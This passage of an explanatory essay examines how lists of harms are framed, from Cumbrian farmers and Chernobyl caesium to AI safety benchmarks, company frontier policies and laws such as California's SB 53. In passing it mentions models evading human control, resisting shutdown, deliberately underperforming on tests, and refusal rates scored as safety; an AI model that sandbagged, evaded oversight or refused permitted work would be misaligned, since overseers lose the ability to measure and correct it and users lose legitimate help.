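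The dispute about the source of the caesium was harder. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio indicates the age of the material. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, while the older material from Sellafield had about ten to one. Scientists said this "fingerprint" showed that Sellafield was not the source. Many farmers did not believe them, and some pointed out that steam from the plant's cooling towers drifted onto the fells exactly where the contamination was worst. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the Windscale fire.

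The farmers were therefore partly right, though they were relying on their distrust of people who had misled them about the fire and had just been wrong about the three weeks, not on knowledge of isotopes. Collins and Evans allow that outsiders can reasonably judge experts by their record in this way. A farmer could be an expert on fences and still be an outsider on isotopes. A bad record is a reason to ask for a second opinion, but it cannot show how much caesium came from each chimney.

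Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, objects that Collins and Evans have missed his point. They ask who is qualified to answer the question, while he asks who decided what the question was. When officials call a dispute a "risk issue", they assume that people are worried only about risk, and that anyone who still disagrees must have misunderstood the science. Wynne thinks worries about risk are always also worries about depending on the institutions in charge. One farmer had a brother who worked at Sellafield and also helped on the farm. Blaming the plant would have strained the farmer's ties with his family and neighbours, but farming friends from further away were convinced it was to blame. He knew he was torn between the two groups, and more data on isotope ratios would not have resolved that conflict.

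Collins and Evans better explain the bentonite trial, in which the farmers knew a fact the scientists needed, but Wynne better explains the missing measurements. The farmers asked the ministry for pre-Chernobyl figures on caesium in the high fells. It sent figures for the wrong date, then figures for the lowland coast. Little or no monitoring of the high fells had taken place. The farmers could not work out the figures afterwards from what they knew about sheep, and the decision to spend money on monitoring would have been partly political. Collins and Evans would presumably agree that citizens should have had a say in that decision, but someone would first have had to ask them about it.

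A weakness of Wynne's position is that no dispute could show it to be wrong if concerns about risk are *always* also about social relationships. If a farmer says he is afraid of leukaemia and an analyst reports that he is really worried about his relations with the authorities, the analyst may be overruling him much as the ministry did. Wynne's interviews make his reading plausible in Cumbria because the farmers themselves brought up the 1957 fire. Other cases would need similar evidence.

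### Where framing should matter most

On this evidence, framing should matter most when it determines what data people collect. An official can correct a badly worded press release the next day, and critics can answer it the same afternoon. But if nobody measures the caesium on a hillside for thirty years, later argument can't supply the missing figures. This kind of framing influences regulators and judges at least as much as the public, and it can also influence the people who chose the frame.

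Framing should matter more when the issue is obscure, when a law or a form has fixed the question, and when the people who would ask a different question have no organisation or money. It should matter even more when harms are slow and scattered, because an accident is then unlikely to make people reconsider the framing. Framing matters in these cases only if a different question would have led to a different answer.

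Framing probably matters much less in a prominent public dispute where newspapers and political parties support both sides and voters made up their minds long ago. It probably also has little influence on people with direct experience of what is in dispute. The ministry's scientists could tell a Cumbrian farmer what the caesium limit was, but they could not have persuaded him that his sheep would eat straw, because he knew from experience that they wouldn't.

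Testing these predictions would mean following many disputes from the start, including those that attract little attention. Most of the famous case studies concern disputes that sociologists noticed because they had become prominent. If framing is strongest where there is no quarrel, those studies may understate how often it works and overstate how often people notice it.

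## Who writes the lists of harms that AI models are tested for

Researchers who test whether an AI model is safe usually start with a harm taxonomy, an organised list of the kinds of harm they will test for. Few people outside the field read these lists, but if a harm is left out, researchers write no test questions for it and collect no data about it. This is easier to fix than the missing caesium measurements on the Cumbrian fells, because anyone with access to a model can write new questions and test it later, once somebody notices the gap.

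### From a list to a grade

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities known for its speed tests of AI hardware and software, released a trial safety benchmark in 2024. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small group drafted the list of harms over ten weeks, drawing on more than 25 earlier taxonomies and interviews with 12 experts from civil society. A harm qualified if most countries treated it as a crime, or if it posed a heightened risk to society or individuals.

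The list had 13 categories, but the benchmark tested only seven: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It had no tests for elections, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content or specialised advice, such as medical advice. Yet Vidgen and colleagues had given election misinformation as an example of a heightened risk to society, and the disclosure of private information as an example of a heightened risk to individuals. They planned to test the other categories later and warned against judging any model by the trial version, so the gap probably did little damage.

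Definitions narrowed the test further. The hate category covered attacks on people for their race or religion but not for their profession or politics, so it excluded abuse of people for being teachers or trade unionists.

The team then produced 43,090 prompts, the messages that testers send to a model, by combining 725 short phrases, such as "make a bomb", with templates for questions and statements. Each prompt had to fit exactly one category, so they wrote none about terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, although they acknowledged that much of the danger from such weapons involves terrorists. Jasanoff's complaint about testing chemicals one at a time applies here too. The team also left out questions that are dangerous only when certain people ask them, such as "What games do 15 year old boys like?", which could come from a parent or a predator.

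The current version, AILuminate, has 12 categories and tests all of them. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official set of 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each category. Elections no longer have their own category and now fall under specialised advice, along with health, law and finance. In this category, assessors check whether advice includes a disclaimer, not whether it is true. A chatbot can therefore pass after giving the wrong polling date if it warns the user to check it, and fail after giving the right date without a warning. The rule is understandable because checking for disclaimers is much easier than checking voting rules, but a good score does not show that voters are getting correct information.

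A group of AI models judges the replies, and MLCommons compares the share that break its rules with the share from a reference system. If 2% of the reference system's replies break the rules, a model gets "Very Good" below 1%, "Good" between 1% and 3%, "Fair" above 3% and "Poor" above 6%. "Excellent" requires less than 0.1%, regardless of the reference system's rate.

People who read only a benchmark's grade learn little about the list of harms behind it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that models perform well on safety tests under normal conditions but worse under deliberate attack. This is a fair summary of the scores, but a reader would have to consult MLCommons's own account to learn that the benchmark does not test for bias.

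MLCommons excludes bias because AILuminate tests one prompt and one reply at a time. To find out whether a model favors men for a job, a tester would compare its replies to many applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and each reply might look unobjectionable alone. Testing single replies therefore excludes some harms before anyone discusses whether they matter. Ghosh and colleagues also state that their taxonomy covers hazardous content and was not designed to assess the risk of actual harm. In that respect it resembles IARC's list of carcinogens more than the EPA's risk estimates for people who eat traces of glyphosate.

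Who writes the prompts also matters. MLCommons commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. MLCommons' main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the subject, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*.

### Lists taken from laws and company rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* takes its categories from policies that governments and companies had already adopted. The researchers read eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers, line by line. They identified 314 narrow categories of risk and grouped them into 45 broader ones. They left out the frameworks companies use to track dangerous capabilities because they wanted to compare outright bans on particular uses of a model.

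The figure of 314 depends partly on how the researchers counted. They combined each kind of privacy violation with each kind of sensitive data, which produced 72 categories, and combined discriminatory activities with 20 personal characteristics, which produced another 60. Together these make up 42% of the list. Someone who treated privacy as one risk would have a much shorter list without overlooking anything.

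A companion study, *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), checked three existing benchmarks against the 45 broader categories. SALAD-Bench, which merges eight earlier benchmarks, covered 32 of them, HEx-PHI covered 23 and HarmBench covered 12. None of the three covered automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, unfair market practices or efforts to discourage people from voting. All three also omitted discrimination against people with protected characteristics, a prominent subject of law and research.

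Zeng and colleagues measured these gaps against their own group's list, which makes benchmarks with a narrower purpose look deficient. HarmBench scored lowest partly because it concentrates on catastrophic misuse. Counting categories also gives academic dishonesty as much weight as weapons development.

Zeng and colleagues' own benchmark has prompts for all 314 categories. One prompt describes a bank customer's income, debts and credit score and asks the model to decide on a $50,000 loan. When the researchers gave 22 models requests of this kind, most made the decision without warning against using it in practice. The three earlier benchmarks could not have revealed this, because they had no category for automated decisions. This is good evidence for the framing explanation, since the finding came from using a different but defensible list.

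The benchmark's main score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines to answer. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of the requests and DBRX Instruct refused 15%. Refusal is clearly right when somebody wants to build a bomb, but less clearly right for a loan application if a bank employee will check the answer. Zeng and colleagues accept that refusing everything may not be ideal and that safety requirements vary between countries and uses.

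The policies behind AIR 2024 differ considerably between countries:

- The 2023 White House executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, warned against using AI to undermine workers' rights or disrupt the labour market. None of the company policies covered this.
- Only Chinese regulations and the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, mentioned disrupting social order, a category that includes "subverting state authority".
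- EU laws mentioned 23 of the 45 broader categories, but the EU's AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven.

DeepSeek had the most comprehensive policies and was the only company that offered its services in all three jurisdictions. A long list may therefore reflect where a company does business rather than how careful it is. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* itself describes China's efforts to make companies avoid some of these risks as censorship. Zeng and colleagues wrote prompts for every category, so a model can raise its safety score by refusing to help with child abuse or to help "damage state interests".

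### What developers write and what reaches the news

People who build models describe risks differently from people who write rules for users. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had not replaced the template's request for information. After removing copied text, the researchers extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the 2,672 cards with original material.

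They compared the developers' concerns with two other collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository then contained 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The AI Incident Database contained 869 cases, mostly from news reports, in which an AI system had failed or caused harm. These are some of the shares they found:

| Type of risk or harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
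|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Of the developers' mentions, 81% concerned either discrimination and toxic content or technical failures. Those two categories accounted for 51% of recorded incidents. In one of the technical failures, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

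Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The evidence on malicious use is much stronger for developers, because researchers' 17% is not far below the 22% among incidents. Duplicates may distort even the developers' figure, because Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of risk for this comparison, so a warning copied into a thousand cards counted a thousand times. Classification errors may also affect it, because the language model they used to classify the risks agreed with human judgement on 84% of a sample of 50.

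The purpose of a model card also explains part of the difference. Developers use the card to describe what a model does badly and usually forbid fraud and other crimes in the terms of use, so a developer who leaves fraud off the card may have addressed it elsewhere. Every company policy in AIR 2024 prohibited some kind of unlawful activity.

News reports are also a biased standard. Journalists can easily report that criminals used a deepfake video to cheat immigrants in Canada, but a gradual decline in job quality produces no single event to report. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the researchers' risks but only 4% of incidents. Researchers could be overestimating these harms or the news could be underreporting them, and the comparison cannot show which.

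MIT also runs the *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to rate each incident in the database for 13 types of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker includes a warning that the scale does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. A "negligible" rating can also mean that no harm of that type was reported. The tracker's results have reached a wider audience through *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

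Job losses are therefore missing from several lists for different reasons. Company policies mainly govern what users may do with a model, and users do not usually ask a chatbot to eliminate jobs. AILuminate examines single replies, none of which puts anyone out of work, and the tracker rates single incidents. The issue could drop off the agenda without anyone intending it, which fits the weaker version of Bachrach and Baratz's nondecision. Economists can still study AI's effects on employment with other data, but their findings will not appear in a model's safety grade.

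### When governments change the list

Governments can change a list deliberately. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said in its press release that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team there would study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

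Kyle's statement to the UK Parliament said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to a select committee, published by the UK Parliament (2025), he added that others were addressing bias and freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said he was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. If the institute had done little work on bias, the change took away less than its critics feared. But Sunak had included bias in the original remit, so the new one was narrower at least on paper.

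With the new team, Britain was more likely to learn how models help people produce abuse images. Outside researchers would struggle to test for this lawfully. But the narrower remit meant the institute was less likely to find that a model treats some groups worse than others. University researchers can still test publicly available models for such unequal treatment, though their findings would not carry the institute's authority.

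In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from it. The revision was still in progress as of August 2026, according to the web page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Companies could still measure misinformation after the change, but those that use the framework as a checklist would have one less reason to do so. The effect on bias depends on the final wording, because the 2023 text also treats fairness and managing harmful bias as features of a trustworthy system.

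A harm can also disappear from public view after somebody has tested for it. The Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November the body had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its staff had also been informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The body may still test for as many harms as before, but outsiders have no new results to check.

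In a joint report on Chinese models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

China's official list, the Basic Security Requirements for generative AI, sets out 31 risks that providers must reduce, according to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*. Some of them, such as gender discrimination, could also appear on a Western list. Other categories in Chinese regulation are there to protect the state. The list also seems to influence company policies, since those of DeepSeek and Baidu cover more than 90% of the risk categories in China's main rules for generative AI.

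Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a leaflet calling for an end to one-party rule, and it refuses. An assessor who treats subversion of the state as a risk would count the refusal as safe, while one who tests for political censorship would count it as a failure. They would reach different conclusions even though they agreed about what the chatbot did and recorded it accurately.

### The case for a short, shared list

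Any test needs a finite list of harms, and people can't compare two models fairly unless both answer the same questions. If every company wrote its own list, each could choose the categories in which its model performed best. Ghosh and colleagues hope that a shared standard will give companies, academics and regulators a common language, and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* makes a similar case for its much longer list.

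Short lists also allow more precise measurements. Zeng and colleagues have 5,694 prompts for 314 categories, or about 18 each, and most of those are reworded versions of roughly six original prompts. If a model refuses half the prompts in a category, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of prompts)

With 18 prompts, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points either way, and the real uncertainty is larger because the prompts resemble each other. AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per category reduce the margin to about 3 points. A team with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more harms and using more prompts for each one.

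This is a strong argument for a short list, but it doesn't determine which harms should be on it. Companies that share a list would also leave out the same harms. If every company used AILuminate, buyers could compare chatbots on hate speech but not on bias.

MLCommons publishes its definitions and limitations and lets anyone join the working group, but most participants are researchers and engineers. The outside organisations that Vidgen and colleagues thank by name include groups concerned with child abuse, antisemitism and human trafficking, all of which the trial benchmark covered, but no trade union. The groups' involvement may not explain why these harms were listed, since they are also widely recognised crimes and relatively easy to define. But a union that wanted to add a category would have to know that the working group existed and find someone with time for its weekly meetings.

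An easier remedy would be to print the untested categories beside the grade. A hospital choosing a chatbot would then see "Very Good" next to "bias: not tested" and could test for bias itself before letting the chatbot advise patients.

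## Which AI risks trigger duties in company policies and law

The lists of risks that AI companies and legislatures write help determine when a developer must test a model, hold back its release or stop building it, so leaving a risk off them has larger consequences than leaving it out of a benchmark that grades safety. Companies call the risks on their lists "tracked categories" and commit to testing for them and applying safeguards at set thresholds. Their ordinary policies cover other risks, usually without a threshold that requires action.

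### From a category to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most dangerous abilities of its models, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. In each category, staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm and set two thresholds, "High" for models that would significantly increase an existing danger and "Critical" for models that would create a new kind. In biology, for example, a model is High if it could help a novice make a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert make a highly dangerous new one.

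Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores it chose in advance. A group of company leaders reviews them and can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. If the group finds that a model has reached the High level in biology or cyberattacks, the model must have adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group, so these duties are self-imposed.

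OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after testing an upcoming model called Astra, the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could carry out such attacks, but it considered the possibility serious enough to announce the next day. The framework had no threshold for a model's ability to change people's political opinions, however strong that ability was.

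### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion had been a tracked category until OpenAI removed it in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new version also set out five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how AI would lead to severe harm.
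- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have brought about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

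OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which of them it failed. A government could plausibly use a chatbot to change enough votes to swing a foreign election. This risk may also be net new, since governments spread propaganda in 2021 but could not cheaply hold a separate conversation with each of a million voters. Persuasion is usually gradual, but its effect on an election is hard to reverse because the losing side can seldom get the vote rerun.

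It is harder to judge how well researchers can measure this risk. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study in which researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned participants to an AI model or to a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. Some of the models had instructions to steer people. Researchers can therefore measure persuasion, but a shift on a questionnaire does not show that a model could be used to steal an election.

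Severity seems to be the main obstacle to covering election interference. OpenAI measures severity in deaths and dollars, but a foreign government can swing an election without killing anyone, and a change of government has no agreed dollar value. This measure therefore excludes such interference almost regardless of how many voters the chatbot deceives.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for handling persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling AI-made content. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and keep investigating influence operations. A ban on campaigning applies however persuasive the model is, so it doesn't need a capability threshold.

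However, the criteria leave more room for judgement than the list suggests. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, which doesn't kill anyone directly, because it might speed up research so much that the company could no longer detect new risks in time. That is a good reason to track it, but it means OpenAI accepted an indirect route to severe harm in this case. An election can also lead to severe harm indirectly, for example by leading to a war.

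OpenAI could also have made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks that don't meet the criteria but that it promises to study. It put nuclear weapons in this group, although it says that nobody can study their development fully without access to classified information. It left persuasion out, even though researchers can study it with volunteers. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

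### A harm that arrives slowly

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million people follow a chatbot's health advice and that subtle errors in it kill one in 20,000 of them every year. The resulting 5,000 deaths a year would be enough for OpenAI to count the harm as severe. But few people would notice the deaths at first, because they would be scattered among many hospitals and look ordinary, and OpenAI could correct the model once somebody found the problem. The harm would therefore not meet the framework's requirement that it be immediate or irremediable. It would probably not meet the requirement that it be new either, because people could already get bad medical advice in 2021. OpenAI might still test the chatbot's medical advice, but the framework would not oblige it to hold the model back.

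OpenAI does test for harms of this kind outside the framework. In April 2025 it wrote that it was studying its models' effects on emotional well-being. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued the company. In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its routine safety tests for new models. The timing suggests that publicized harm helped turn a research subject into a standard test, though OpenAI may have been planning the change anyway. Emotional reliance did not become a tracked category, so a bad score does not trigger the framework's safeguards.

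### What Google and Anthropic track

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added it as a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed a new set of tests for harmful manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

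The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the public can use a model that reaches its manipulation threshold. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It argues that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, which counts against very costly measures to protect the model from theft. It still recommends the same level of security as for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI had made a similar point about society's defences when it removed persuasion from its list of risks. The companies largely agreed about how persuasion works but disagreed about whether that was a reason to leave it out.

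The category probably encouraged research at Google, though Flynn and colleagues write that the threshold itself builds on earlier studies of manipulation. In April 2026 Google also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. So far these cover weapons and the risk that models evade human control, but not manipulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and for automated research. It leaves other concerns to the company's usage rules and research on AI's effects on society. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December.

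Even when two companies track the same risk, they may put the threshold in different places. Both OpenAI and Anthropic worry that AI will accelerate AI research. For Anthropic, one way to reach the threshold is to double the rate of progress, which it defines as making two years' progress in one. If an ordinary year's improvements in computing and algorithms are together worth a factor of 9, a doubled year must be worth

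9 × 9 = 81

and not 18. OpenAI sets one of its two tests for Critical at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. A company whose research had sped up threefold could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold without passing that one, though the two companies also measure from different starting points.

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had reached the acceleration threshold in its policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing to investors in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A document on its newest model, dated the day before the filing, gave the uncertain judgement that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the policy covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects. If the policy had covered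 only observed acceleration, the same evidence might have led to the opposite decision.

The consequences of reaching a threshold differ too. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical threshold. Anthropic plans measures such as closer monitoring of its own AI development and a review by at least one outside expert. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone, because less careful developers would then set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* defends this position on balance, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. The defence is fair, but Anthropic's position means that a risk can be on the company's list without giving it a firm duty to stop.

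### What California counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned some of these voluntary practices into law. As signed in September 2025, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

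Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model.

The word "catastrophic" covers very different amounts of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses an academic definition that mentions several million deaths.

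| Source | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| OpenAI ("severe harm") | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| Chin | Widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order |
| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |

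An attack that killed 500 people with a model's help could count as a catastrophe under California law but fall short of severe harm in OpenAI's framework. The hypothetical chatbot whose bad medical advice kills 5,000 people a year would not count as a catastrophe under California law, because the deaths happen in thousands of separate incidents and bad medical advice is not among the causes the law lists.

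Companies have dealt with the mismatch by writing separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May (OpenAI, 2026), uses a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion to meet the company's legal obligations, while OpenAI keeps the higher threshold in its own policy. Anthropic also handles the statutory definition separately. California can therefore make companies report on a wider range of harms without changing which harms would lead them to stop development.

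### Counting operations

SB 53 covers only "frontier models", and it sorts models by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. Researchers often estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over half the threshold. If its developer then used another 5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers, the total would be 1.04 × 10²⁶. The law counts reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training, so this model would just qualify.

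The threshold already misses many leading models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His figure would mean less if it left out reinforcement learning, but the forum user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that a clarification on Twitter confirmed it was included.

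This does not exempt Anthropic from the law. A commenter who replied to backslashN thought Anthropic's largest models had probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, and one such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer. But the law does not require a report when a company releases a model below the threshold, even if that model is more capable than an older one above it.

The threshold has the same weakness as the EU's count of edited nucleotides, since it measures how a product is made rather than what it does. But a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, and a model cannot lower the figure by deliberately doing badly on a test, one of the behaviours OpenAI studies as a research category. The threshold is also easy to revise. SB 53 requires a state agency to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definition.

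The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore have the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models, while the model falls outside California's definition. The Act's preamble also counts computation used to generate artificial training data, which SB 53 does not mention.

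Limits could also be based on measurements of the model itself. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would cross each limit only after getting better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss would reflect improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses, but not what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to make up for such drawbacks.

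### The EU's four risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how providers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Chin lists its four systemic risks as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Other researchers have drawn up much longer lists. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one with 13 categories, including discrimination, fundamental rights, democracy, the economy and the environment.

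The independent experts who wrote the code included large-scale discrimination in its list of risks in the first draft, in November 2024. In the third draft, in March 2025, they moved it to a separate list of risks that providers could choose to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. They pointed out that the Act's own definition of systemic risk mentions harm to fundamental rights, and argued that a voluntary code should not narrow a law. The final code, published in July 2025, requires providers to always assess the four named risks. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess any they judge to be systemic.

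The features the drafters used to choose risks, which Chin summarises, help explain their reasons. They include whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities, how fast it does harm, whether the harm cascades, and whether anyone can reverse it. Discrimination ranks low on several of these. A crude scoring program can reject women as effectively as an advanced model, and an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant. The AI Act also has separate rules for hiring and credit systems, which Irigoyen and colleagues include among its high-risk uses. A developer who doesn't know how customers will use a model may struggle to assess its effect on each customer.

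The argument that other rules already cover this risk is strong when a company sells a hiring system, because a regulator can see and inspect that product. It is weaker when thousands of managers paste CVs into the same chatbot. No single manager is likely to notice a bias, but the model's provider could test for one. The final code still allows that test, but the provider decides whether the risk is systemic enough to require it.

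The code did lead OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk again, but not to set a threshold for it. OpenAI's document of May 2026 covers four risk areas: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI describes tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for all of them except manipulation, where it writes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This may be right about influence operations, which investigators can recognise from the behaviour of many accounts. But a model's test score can't trigger a safeguard if nobody has decided which score is too high.

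### Who has to prove the danger

Another dispute is over who must prove what before a government can stop a model. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. They also disliked a provision that would override some state laws. Anthropic said this provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

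In the case of Astra, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. A government with the same evidence would probably lose in court under the leaked bill, because failing to rule out a capability does not prove that a catastrophe is imminent. The word "imminent" also excludes slow harms, however large. Parker set the Windscale objectors a similar standard of proof when he asked them to prove that one plant would commit Britain to a plutonium economy.

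A good reason for a demanding standard is that an official who could ban a model on suspicion might do so to punish a company or help its rival. A judge would be a check on that. But the developer usually has the best evidence about its model, so the government would need a way to get that evidence before it could prove anything. The month after the leak, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold it back "when something looks wrong". A model can look wrong long before anyone can prove an imminent catastrophe, though Amodei's sentence isn't a legal standard.

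### The case for short lists

The best argument for a short list is that attention is limited. OpenAI set a high threshold for what counts as severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic keeps its policy narrow for much the same reason. A safety team that had to write a threshold and a safeguards report for each of AIR 2024's 314 categories would have less time for biological weapons.

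Even the risks that most companies track are hard to measure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the EU's code requires "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and that experts do not agree on what they are. A duty to assess the erosion of democracy would be vaguer still. It would also be hard to enforce, because two honest judges could easily disagree about whether a chatbot had damaged public debate, whereas a court can establish whether an incident killed more than 50 people.

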